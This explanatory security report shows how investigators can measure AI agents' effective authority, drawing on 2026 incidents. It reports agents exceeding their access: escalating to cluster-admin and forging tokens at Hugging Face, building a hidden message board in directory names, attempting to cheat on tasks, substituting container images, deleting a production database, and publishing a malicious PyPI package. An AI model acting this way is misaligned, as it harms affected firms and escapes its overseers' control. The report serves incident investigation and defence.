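These rights are easy to overlook because they look like routine administration. In Teleport's *Managing Trusted Clusters With IaC*, a sample role for setting up connections between clusters includes permission to list, read and create tokens that let other clusters join. That permission takes up a line or two, next to a line about user accounts. The right to change a broker's settings can give an agent even more access. Teleport's *Looking up Values from Secrets* warns that anyone who can edit some of its configuration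 objects in Kubernetes can become a Teleport administrator and retrieve the sensitive values stored there. An agent with that right can therefore grant itself access that no existing rule gives it.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, explains why a token's audience, the service meant to accept it, often doesn't limit the damage a caller can do. The payroll service will reject a token made for the storage service, but a caller with the right to request tokens can ask for one with payroll as its audience. The audience therefore restricts a thief with an existing token much more than a caller that can request new ones.

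A flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID shows how far a right to manage identities can extend without anyone changing a setting. Applications act in Entra ID through identities called service principals. Microsoft's agent platform, then in preview, gave agents their own identities, and Microsoft added a role called Agent ID Administrator to manage those identities. According to Microsoft's documentation, the role covered only agent-related objects.

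Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that in February 2026 its researchers found that a user with only the Agent ID Administrator role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a credential to a service principal and then sign in as it. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in Entra ID. The user could add the credential only after becoming the owner, so the takeover depended on the role's permission to change owners.

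Silverfort's explanation is that Microsoft built agent identities on ordinary service principals, and that the check on who could change an owner did not distinguish between the two. Silverfort inferred this from the role's behaviour, and it is plausible. Silverfort sells identity security, but its main finding doesn't depend on its word alone. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, finished rolling out a fix by 9 April and paid a bounty.

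It is less clear how many organisations the flaw exposed. Silverfort found that about 99% of the customer environments it examined had at least one privileged service principal and just over half used agent identities, but it also says few had begun to assign the role. It doesn't say how many environments it examined, and its customers may not be typical.

An investigator looking at an incident from March 2026 could easily underestimate this role's reach, because both the documentation and a test of the role today would show less access than it had then. Reversing the logged settings changes wouldn't correct the error, because Microsoft changed the software and the customer's settings stayed the same. The investigator has to check which flaws the vendor fixed after the incident as well as which permissions the customer changed.

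If an agent had used the flaw to take over an unrelated service principal, that would count as exploited access. The same takeover would have been within the agent's effective authority if an administrator had given the agent a role meant to manage every service principal. The two cases differ in whether the role was working as Microsoft intended, although the agent's steps and log entries might have been identical in both.

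### How one worker led to most of the clusters

In July 2026 the agents that broke into Hugging Face moved through several brokers in about half a day. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes this, and several security companies have since published their own analyses of it. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) is among the more useful because it quotes at length from Hugging Face's account of its own mistakes.

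By the morning of 11 July the agents were running code inside a worker that processed datasets. The worker could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine temporary credentials for its own role. The agents collected these credentials and used them to authenticate to the cluster as that machine. Hugging Face has since blocked its workers from reaching the metadata service.

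Acting as the machine, the agents asked Kubernetes for tokens belonging to the storage driver, the software that connects pods to storage, and received tokens valid for 24 hours. trackr.live notes that the cluster issued these tokens through the supported procedure and that the agents did not steal them. The agents then used another standard Kubernetes feature to list what the storage driver's accounts could do, much as an investigator would afterwards.

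The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no policy that rejected pods with privileged access to the machine they ran on. The agents created a privileged pod, took full control of its machine and spread to eleven machines in all. They then read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single object that held 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as writing that everything afterwards "descends from" this object.

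One of those keys was the credential for an internal connector, an access broker in front of many of Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker one credential for all of them and bound it to system:masters, the built-in Kubernetes group whose members have full administrator rights. In the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." A single request to the broker also returned its complete list of destinations, including each cluster's address, so the agents did not need to search for them.

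The agents had administrator access on two clusters within one second, and they then reached most of the others that used the same binding. (OpenAI's report describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster.) This speed was due more to the configuration than to how fast AI agents work. Once the agents had the credential, the second cluster required nothing more than the first, and a simple script could have been just as quick.

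noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the connector step at 22:43 UTC. Delinea places the reading of the worker's own Kubernetes token at 10:10 that morning, so the whole climb took about twelve and a half hours.

A useful inventory entry for the connector would have listed the clusters that accepted its credential and the credential's group on each. Readers would have learned almost nothing from an entry that accurately listed one service account with one credential. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, recommends a separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions needed there, and a broker that does not disclose every destination to one short-lived client. This is sensible, but separate credentials help much less if the organisation stores them together. If Hugging Face had stored one connector key per cluster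 in the object that held the shared key, the agents would have obtained them all in the same read.

Delinea says the escalation took twelve steps, that the agents read credentials in ten and minted new tokens in two, and that none required them to defeat an authentication control. This count is hard to reconcile with Delinea's list, which labels only four steps as reads and includes the malicious code that ran in the worker. Its account of the last step also describes the agents minting further tokens. The claim that no control was defeated covers only authentication. The agents got into the worker through software vulnerabilities, and an investigator should not overlook this because they later used valid credentials.

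trackr.live's version is more careful. After the initial code execution, it says, nearly every step used credentials the environment was built to accept or permissions it had already granted. For OpenAI's agents this does not turn the access into authority, since they had obtained the connector credential, like Hugging Face's other production credentials, through exploited access.

But if Hugging Face had run its own agent in that worker to convert datasets, the machine's identity, the storage driver's tokens, the 136 keys and the connector would all have been available in the environment the company gave it. Its effective authority would have included administrator access to most of the clusters, even though its list of permissions described a file-conversion job. It seems better to count taking control of the underlying machine as part of that authority, because Hugging Face's settings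 let the storage driver create a pod without the separation between a pod and its host, and to record the objection that this step defeats a control.

### Why a signing key reaches further than a token

When an agent requests a token from a broker, the broker can refuse, limit the token or record the request. An agent with the broker's signing key can avoid all three by signing its own tokens. The broker signs the contents of each token with this private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is correct, they can't tell from it whether the broker or somebody else produced the token.

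If a thief steals a token that lets its holder read invoices as Dana until 14:00, the thief gets only that access. With the signing key, the thief could write a new token that names Omar as the user, the payroll service as the audience and next week as the expiry date. The firm's login service will have no record of the new token, because the service never issued it.

The secrets the agents took from Hugging Face included such a key, and the agents used it to mint short-lived identity tokens. Hugging Face noted that holding the key "is broader than holding a stolen token" because the holder can issue valid tokens on demand. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the forged tokens only in requests to read the agents' own private datasets, and Hugging Face has replaced the key. Those requests are evidence of the authority the agents exercised, but they don't establish what the key would have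 let them access.

To work that out, the investigator lists every service that trusted the key, the identities each service would have accepted, and what those identities could do. The key may not have given access to everything. As trackr.live points out, a service can reject a validly signed token because of its issuer, audience, subject or expiry, or because a separate check shows that the named user lacks permission. Audience restrictions are a weak defence against somebody with the key, because they can write in whatever audience the service expects. A separate permission check helps more, although the key holder can try to get round it by naming a user who has the permission.

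Forged tokens seem to be detectable in some cases, although Delinea argues that they aren't because each one validates. Hatagale suggests flagging valid tokens that arrive from an unexpected source. If the login service and the receiving services both record token identifiers, an investigator can also look for tokens that a service accepted but the login service never issued. Both methods require the firm to have kept the relevant records.

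Organisations can keep a signing key in special hardware or a cloud key service so that no program can read it, but the right to use the key then needs as much attention as the key itself. trackr.live warns that if the key service will sign anything a program submits, an attacker who controls that program can obtain forged tokens without seeing the key. It proposes a separate signing service that checks the issuer, user, audience and lifetime before it signs. In the inventory, unrestricted permission to sign counts as a right to mint tokens, whatever the cloud provider calls it.

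### What brokers do well and when it fails

A well-run broker can still be safer than the usual alternative, which is to give each program permanent passwords and keys that people copy into settings files and forget. The broker issues credentials that expire soon, keeps a central record of who received them and gives each caller only the access it needs.

One of the 136 keys was a stored key for joining Hugging Face's private network, and Delinea counts 181 device enrolments made with it over the campaign. Tailscale, which makes the network software, says that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With federation, a program proves its identity each time it needs access and keeps no reusable key. Tailscale has an interest in recommending its own features, but its reasoning holds for an agent that searches files for keys, because there would be no reusable key to find. An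 agent already running inside the program could probably still offer the same proof as the program.

Short token lifetimes protect better against a credential that leaks and is found later than against an agent that acts at once. The storage driver's 24-hour tokens lasted nearly twice as long as the agents took to get from the worker to the connector. Even a one-hour lifetime might have been too long. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on an AI workload in Microsoft's Kubernetes service. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived, and a one-hour token lasts about forty times that long.

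A central record helps only if it separates one caller from another. Delinea observes that when every cluster depends on the same connector credential, nobody can tell from the credential which cluster used it. Kubernetes machines also request fresh tokens for their pods all day, so a single request doesn't stand out. trackr.live suggests searching for machines that requested a token for an account that had no pod running on them. Somebody also has to respond to what the records show. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the intrusion but didn't raise the alert's priority or call the on-call staff. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

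If a broker opens connections with its own credential, anyone who obtains that credential can bypass the rules for callers, even if those rules are all correct. The credential is usually more powerful than anything a single caller receives, because it needs enough access to serve every caller. Teleport gives a related warning that an attacker who compromises its central proxy can ask the proxies of other clusters to connect to sensitive resources, and it advises customers to restrict those connections with a firewall. At Hugging Face, rules about which employee could reach which cluster would not have constrained anyone who held the connector's credential. The investigator should therefore list the broker's own credential in a separate row of the inventory, with everything it opens, and check who could read it during the time window.

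## Measure the reach of tokens issued by outside vendors

An investigator can usually read the rules of a firm's own identity brokers, but firms also keep much of their data with outside vendors, which issue tokens under their own rules. A vendor typically gives each customer organisation a tenant, a separate area of its service that contains the organisation's users, data and settings. Administrators decide what each user in the tenant can see, but those decisions don't limit every token.

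Suppose the firm keeps records on 900 customers with an online sales vendor, and Dana can see the 40 she looks after. If the invoice agent connects to the vendor with Dana's token, it can reach at most those 40. If the IT manager instead connected the agent with a key for the firm's whole account, it may be able to reach all 900, even when it is working for Dana. An investigator who checked only Dana's permissions and the agent's account on the file server would miss this possible access to the other 860.

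A vendor tenant token gives access to an organisation's whole account at a vendor, rather than to one user's part of it. The agent can't use all of that access if the connector, the software that links it to the vendor's service, doesn't expose the token to the agent and lets it look up only one customer at a time.

### Who agreed to the token and what it covers

Vendors name their tokens inconsistently, so the investigator should classify each one by its properties. The table gives typical answers, which the investigator has to check with each vendor.

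| Kind of token | Who consented | What it covers | How long it lasts | Name in the vendor's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User token | The user, sometimes with an administrator's approval | What the user can reach, within the token's scopes | Often an hour or so, but the app can usually renew it | The user, sometimes with the app's name |
| App installation token | An administrator, or the owner of the area where the app runs | The resources the installer chose, possibly all of them | Often an hour or so, but the app can request another while it remains installed | The app |
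| Workspace bot token | Whoever installed the bot in the organisation's shared workspace | What the bot's scopes and memberships allow | Often until somebody revokes it | The bot |
| Account-wide API key | Whoever created the key, often without a consent screen | Everything in the account, unless the vendor offers limits | Often until somebody deletes it | The key or the account's owner |

A vendor's access can outlast its access token. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that when a user authorises an app, Google issues an access token and a refresh token, which the app stores on its own servers. The app uses the refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again. An investigator who finds a one-hour token should therefore look for the grant behind it, which may be years old.

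### Find every token the agent could read

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. To fix a credential mismatch, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

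Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to PocketOS's services. He says he didn't know that it could also delete production data. The agent deleted the volume with one request, which he says took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account of the deletion. Railway had recovered all the data by the time the post was published. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway says it also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. The recovery greatly reduced the harm, but an investigator should still record that the token could remove both the live database and the backups the customer was relying on.

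Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. But Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token covers every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. A user can also grant specific permissions to an outside app through OAuth. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of the four.

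Crane was therefore wrong about environments but seems to have been right about operations. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even a project token could do anything in its environment, so a token for changing production domains could also delete production volumes. Abdelwahab says "the right scope existed", but that is true only if the domain work didn't need a production token. If it did need one, a project token would have protected the company's other projects and environments but not this database.

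Because PocketOS had left its own token in a file the agent could read, everything the token allowed counts as part of the agent's effective authority and should be marked as unintended. Crane also quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, and it doesn't affect what the token permitted.

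To find such tokens, the investigator has to search everything the agent could read, not just the task's folder, including settings files, environment variables (values a program receives when it starts) and the configuration of each tool and connector. The search should also cover tokens that a connector's vendor stores on its own servers, since the agent may be able to use them without holding a copy. For each token, the investigator records who created it and why, but leaves its reach blank until the vendor's records show it.

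### Read the scopes from the vendor's side

An employee may remember connecting a writing assistant but not which permissions they granted it. The vendor that issued the token should have a record of those scopes. SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* explains that a Google Workspace administrator can see the outside apps employees have authorised, and their scopes, under API controls in the admin console. Google also logs new grants, which can help if somebody has since removed an app.

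The incident in SlashID's title began with an app of this sort, the "AI Office Suite" that Context.ai had offered. Its AI agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder entered the company's cloud environment in March 2026 and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, a hosting platform for websites and applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee do this.

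According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's individual Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. Such variables can contain database passwords, signing keys and tokens for other services. One employee's consent to an office tool therefore put some customers' accounts with other vendors at risk. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

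Despite its name, "Allow All" appears to have granted a user token, not access to the whole company's data. Push Security (2026) explains that an app authorised this way can reach only what its user can reach, including shared drives, shared calendars and documents shared by colleagues. The investigator therefore needs to find the overlap between the token's scopes and the user's own permissions, as with Microsoft's delegated permissions. That overlap can be very large for an employee with access to a lot of shared data.

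SlashID says that nobody has disclosed the exact scopes in this case. It infers from what the product did and from press reports that they probably included full access to Google Drive, read-only access to Gmail and management of the user directory. The directory scope would have added a great deal if the employee was an administrator, but little if the employee couldn't manage other users. Read-only access to email can expose passwords and sign-in links in the inbox. Vercel's bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker got from the token to control of the account, so an investigator shouldn't assume that these scopes were enough to take it over.

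A human attacker appears to have carried out this intrusion, which Trend Micro traces to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. PiunikaWeb's *Vercel CEO blames AI for accelerating internal data breach* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive said AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, but neither company says that one of Context.ai's agents misused its access. The case is still relevant to agents because Context.ai held the tokens so that its agents could act for users. An agent with unrestricted use of that employee's token could have opened the same files and messages as the attacker.

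### Check what the scopes permit in practice

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reported that the attacker later took the tokens for customers' integrations from Drift's cloud environment.

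*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the attacker used these tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce tenants between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for credentials. The paper attributes the campaign to an outside threat actor, so the chat agent did not decide to take the data.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and network company, was one of the victims and published an unusually detailed account. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The stolen credential let the attacker list what appeared to be every type of object in Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant and count its accounts, contacts and users. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, where customers can paste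 keys when asking for help.

A list of object types doesn't prove that the credential could read every record of each type. The investigator has to check the permissions of the account the integration connects through, which may not match any employee's. Searching the logs for an employee's name could miss the theft. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to look in Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user".

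What the attacker took is also a poor guide to the token's limits, because someone who wanted support cases would have had little reason to try everything else. Cloudflare concludes that the exposure was limited to support cases, but its timeline includes a query for the names and email addresses of up to 20 users, so the conclusion may refer only to the bulk export.

Drift's tokens for Google Workspace gave access to much less. The attacker used some of them to read email on 9 August, but Larsen and colleagues say the tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, not for other mailboxes in the same organisation. An inventory that listed only "Drift" would hide this difference, so each integration needs its own entry.

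The number of victims of the Salesloft Drift breach is uncertain. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which isn't a count of confirmed thefts. The Record reported that attempts to use a stolen Drift token against Okta's Salesforce tenant failed, so a token's listed scopes can overstate what its holder can do.

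Cloudflare recommends limiting the network addresses from which a token works, which can make a stolen token fail. But an agent that runs at an approved address would pass the same check. The investigator should therefore subtract access for a restriction only if it would have stopped the agent in its actual position.

### List the write and delete operations

A write token lets its holder change or create objects. Its scope may contain the word "write", but it may instead say "manage" or "full access", and an account-wide key may have no named scopes at all. The investigator should find the vendor's documentation from the time of the incident and list every operation that the token allowed, with deletion on a separate line from editing. For the firm, part of the list might look like this:

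| Token | Why the firm created it | What it can change or delete | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's user token at the sales vendor | To look up customers | It can edit Dana's 40 customer records | Yes, from each record's history |
| The firm's account key at the sales vendor | To match invoices to customers | It can edit or delete all 900 records | Only within 30 days |
| A token at the hosting provider | To change web addresses | It can delete the website's database | No |

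The last column shows which access the investigator should check first. The result of that check may depend on how the agent made its request. Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data when someone deleted a volume through its dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway added the same delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. An investigator who tested only the dashboard, or who tested the API today, would wrongly conclude that PocketOS had two days to reverse the deletion.

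The list should also include permission to create objects, even if the objects seem harmless, because another system may act on them.

### What the firm's own access review can miss

Many firms hold periodic access reviews, in which managers confirm that each employee still needs certain permissions. A review based on staff and internal accounts will miss an app that an employee connected without the firm buying it. Push Security, which sells software that finds such connections, says it sees an average of 17 different AI app integrations per organisation in Microsoft's and Google's services alone. The organisations it observes may not be typical, but the Vercel case shows that even one integration can matter.

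Connections between two outside vendors are harder to review. Push Security notes that the firm needs a complete list of its apps and administrator access to each, and that each app must let administrators remove grants made by users. If an employee set up an app personally, the firm may have no administrator access to it.

Even a complete list of grants doesn't show who has copied a token. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* describes how an app that stores many users' long-lived tokens becomes a valuable target, since an intruder can reach every connected tenant from one place. The customer depends on the vendor to detect and report the theft. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August 2025, but Cloudflare received notice only on 23 August and had no reason before then to think the disconnection involved a breach of its own data.

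Cloudflare also warns that logs of traffic between two vendors can be hard to capture. If the firm can't see a grant, a stored token or how the token was used, the investigator should write "unknown" in the inventory and name the vendor that could answer.

### Why vendors issue broad tokens

Vendors have a reasonable case for broad access. Push Security describes a typical AI workflow that takes data from one application, analyses it in another, puts the result in a presentation and sends it to people. An agent that had to stop for consent at every step would save its user little time. Automated scripts have similar needs, and Abdelwahab says they have long relied on Railway's interface to carry out any authenticated request. Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, but that would also halt a script that deletes old test data overnight.

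Finer scopes take more work to use as well as to build. If a hosting provider let customers choose among 20 operations in three environments for each of ten projects, a single token could involve 600 choices. Few people would make them all carefully, and someone whose script failed because it lacked one permission might well grant every permission. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's own process made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

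Finer scopes would not have prevented every loss. If Cloudflare needed Drift only to open new support cases, permission to create cases without reading them would have protected the existing ones. But if Drift needed to read earlier cases to help customers, even a token limited to cases would have exposed the text that the attacker took.

But convenience justifies broad access much better for a product that does many things than for PocketOS's token, which was needed only to change domains. A permission limited to that task would have been enough and would have blocked the deletion. Vendors can also make deletion safer without adding scopes, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, although a delay can't undo data theft.

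Railway now directs agents to its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose the projects and offers a fixed set of tools. Adding this safer option doesn't remove older tokens, such as the one PocketOS's agent found on disk and used to call the API directly. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's limits mean an agent can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong. If an agent could use both the server and an older token, the investigator has to count the access that each one gave.

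## Work out what the agent could set in motion by creating things

An investigator can use the accounts, brokers and vendor tokens to work out what the agent could do with its own requests. The agent may also have been able to make other systems act by creating something they would later process.

Suppose the firm lets its invoice agent save spreadsheets of approved invoices in a folder called Summaries. At 02:00 each night, a payments program opens every new spreadsheet there and pays the suppliers it lists, up to £5,000 each. The agent has no permission to use the firm's bank account. But if it adds a row for a supplier that doesn't exist, a stranger may receive £5,000, and only the payments program will appear in the bank's records. The inventory would list the agent's right as "can create files in Summaries", with no mention of payments.

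An artifact is anything an agent creates that lasts and others can read, run or rely on, such as a file, package, workflow or account. A consumer is a system or person that later reads, runs or relies on it, using its own permissions. Here the spreadsheet is the artifact, and the payments program is a consumer in much the same position as Hardy's confused deputy.

As with other indirect access, the consumer's permissions set only an upper limit on what the agent could do through it. The payments program might be able to read ten years of bank statements, but it takes only names and amounts from a spreadsheet, so the agent could cause payments without being able to read the statements. But if a consumer runs the artifact as a program, the agent may be able to do anything the consumer can. The investigator should therefore find out early which consumers run the artifacts they receive.

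### Four effects of creating something

Creating an artifact can extend an agent's authority in four ways:

- A consumer executes the artifact, or acts on its contents, with the consumer's own permissions.
- The artifact is itself an account or credential, which gives the agent a new identity.
- The artifact carries messages between parties that somebody meant to keep separate.
- The artifact stays after the agent has stopped, and may keep working.

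One object can have several of these effects. On 26 May 2026, agents in an OpenAI workload used exposed Hugging Face tokens to put a small web application on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the application returned its first successful response four minutes later, and within another minute an agent was using it to send a search request to Google. The application ran on Hugging Face's servers, carried requests to places the agents wanted to reach, and could stay online after they had finished. The tokens were found credentials, so the application was not part of the agents' effective authority, but an agent with its own Hugging Face account could have produced the same effects.

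New accounts need particular attention because they can keep working after the agent loses the credential that created them. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service, and within 22 minutes created two more users with administrator access. On 9 July, agents got Artifactory to issue anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

### Ask five questions about each kind of object

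The investigator starts by listing every kind of object the agent could create during the time window. Much of this list comes from the write scopes of the agent's tokens, but some objects don't look like files or packages. On 19 July, for example, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. A load balancer directs incoming traffic to servers, and these may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

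An agent can sometimes create an object by trying to read one. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that used Artifactory to request discussion pages with made-up names from a software hosting service. Artifactory saved the names in its cache, where other agents could read them. The investigator should therefore check what each service keeps after an ordinary read request, even if the agent's permissions don't include the word "write".

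For each kind of object, the investigator then asks who consumes it, under which identity, after what check, how soon, and who can see it. If the firm has given its invoice agent several new jobs, the answers might look like this:

| What the agent can create | Who consumes it | Under which identity | After what check | How soon | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet in Summaries | The payments program | An account that can pay suppliers | The columns have the right headings | At 02:00 | Finance staff |
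| A proposed change to the firm's website code | The build server | An account that can read the website's passwords | None | Within a minute | All developers |
| A guest account on the file server | Anyone with its password | The guest account | None | At once | The IT manager |
| A folder name in a shared directory | Other sessions of the agent | Whatever account each session uses | None | When they next list the directory | Everyone with access to the directory |

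To find consumers, the investigator has to look beyond the agent's settings. The payments program's settings include the Summaries folder but may not mention invoice-agent. The investigator can check scheduled jobs, build servers, malware scanners, search indexes and other AI agents that read the same location. If one consumer creates something that another uses, the investigator asks the same questions about the new object.

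The important check happens before the consumer first acts. Checking the spreadsheet's column headings prevents a formatting error but not a false payment. The program sends the money at 02:00, so a review by Finance at 09:00 is too late to stop it, though Finance may be able to recover the money.

The timing shows whether anyone could realistically have intervened. Once OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's workers, their script fetched a file of commands from a Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. People would have had almost no time to notice a new command before the workers acted on it.

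That dataset was also public at the time, so visibility needs its own column. According to OpenAI, another evaluation workload read four files of results there without directly accessing the production workers. A list of the accounts that connected to those workers would have missed that workload. Encryption can limit what a viewer learns. Agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and put the parts in a public dataset. Anyone might have been able to download the parts, but they would have needed the key to read them.

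### Notes left with permission to install packages

The agents' first message board began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it created a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and write their own.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It had responded to the administrator takeover, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the message board was. Agents could still create directories, and on 8 July they began putting messages in the directory names.

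Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that tried creating directories while it looked for a way to cheat on its task. Seven hours later, it had concluded that the task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same cache. It then created a directory whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A directory name holds little text, so the agents split files into pieces, and fewer than 6,000 files took up about a million entries in the cache.

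An inventory that described the agents' access as "install packages" would have been accurate but would have missed the board, because agents needed no further permission to create directories. Answering the five questions would have shown that a directory could carry messages, because any agent using that part of the cache could read its name, no check came first, and the name was visible as soon as another agent listed the directory. An investigator working before the event could reasonably have recorded a possible channel, but could not have predicted that agents would use it or that they would leave 70,000 messages.

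The board let each agent use what other agents had found. An agent posted 14 Hugging Face user credentials there on 10 July. OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 agent later took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. If agents can exchange messages, an investigator who works out each agent's access separately will therefore underestimate it.

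Agents may also follow requests they read on such a board. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. But one agent read about the attack on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. The investigator therefore needs the transcripts to find out what each recipient did.

### A substituted image with no known consumer

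A container image is a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs. When a system starts a container, it usually fetches the image by name. In ExploitGym, each agent's target program ran in a separate container. For many tasks, agents could not break into the target through the specified vulnerability, so they built altered versions of the target that they could break into.

Starting on 9 July, an evaluation workload tried to substitute one of the agents' own images for a trusted one. Agents used leaked credentials to publish the image through someone else's account at an outside storage service. The workload then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to cache the image under the trusted image's name. Publishing the image involved found credentials and substituting it involved exploited access, but the investigator still needs to know what the image could have done.

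OpenAI concludes that if the system that starts target containers had created or restarted one, it could have fetched the substituted image and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image.

Wijk and colleagues appear to describe the same effort. They never saw Artifactory serve an altered target, and they are less sure than OpenAI that it could have, because the evaluation might not have fetched its targets from that cache. They didn't have time to check. An investigator should record that the substitution is confirmed, that OpenAI considers execution possible, and that the evidence doesn't show any execution occurred.

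The agents also had some control over how soon the altered version would be loaded. They recruited other agents that had little budget left and asked them to bring down their own targets, hoping that the evaluation would load the altered version when it restarted those targets. If an agent can trigger the consumer, the consumer's normal schedule doesn't show how long people had to remove the artifact.

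Removing the image once might not have been enough either. Wijk and colleagues found agents offering to check the cache for each other's altered images and replace any that were missing. The aim was to keep the images there even if the agent that added them crashed or finished.

### A build that ran before anyone merged the code

Developers usually propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. Many companies use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the proposed code, often before anyone has reviewed it. Authors can mark a pull request as a draft to show that it is unfinished.

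On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face repository and open a draft pull request. According to noze, they worked through a compromised GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions, which could write code and pull requests. OpenAI says the draft triggered the repository's automated workflow, which executed a network beacon, a small signal that shows code has run. Somebody later closed the pull request and deleted the branch. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or production.

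ZenML, which keeps a database of cases involving AI systems, gives a somewhat different account. It says the agents opened pull requests to collect more credentials through the build system, but execution policies blocked the attempts. Both accounts could be true if the build ran the beacon and a policy then blocked something more harmful. OpenAI's account seems the better evidence on whether any code ran, because OpenAI investigated its own agents' activity and had little reason to invent a further success for them.

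This draft triggered a build without being merged, which can happen even if a company is correct that nobody can change its software without a colleague's approval. For a pull request, the "after what check" column should therefore record what has to happen before the build starts, and the merge rules should go on a separate line. The investigator also needs to know the build's permissions and any passwords or keys it could read at the time, because the beacon shows that the agents could run code there but not how much that code could have reached.

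The agents' access to the GitHub App was exploited access. But if Hugging Face had given one of its own coding agents permission to open pull requests in that repository, that agent's effective authority would have included the automated build, even without permission to merge anything.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

When an agent publishes something openly, people and systems that the agent knows nothing about may use it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case, which the company found when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In one exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding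 between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

The model found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers that included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No package with that name existed. The model expected that if it published one, the company's systems would install it automatically, so it built a malicious package with that name.

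To publish the package, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number for an email account, and tried to obtain money to pay for the number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that worked, registered with PyPI and uploaded the package.

The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to look for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to access more of the company's systems. Anthropic says the model didn't know this company existed when uploading the package.

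This description comes from Anthropic itself, which published it while arranging an independent review. Still, the case clearly shows that internet access can include the ability to publish software. Nobody had given the model a PyPI account or permission to publish, but it could obtain both from services open to the public.

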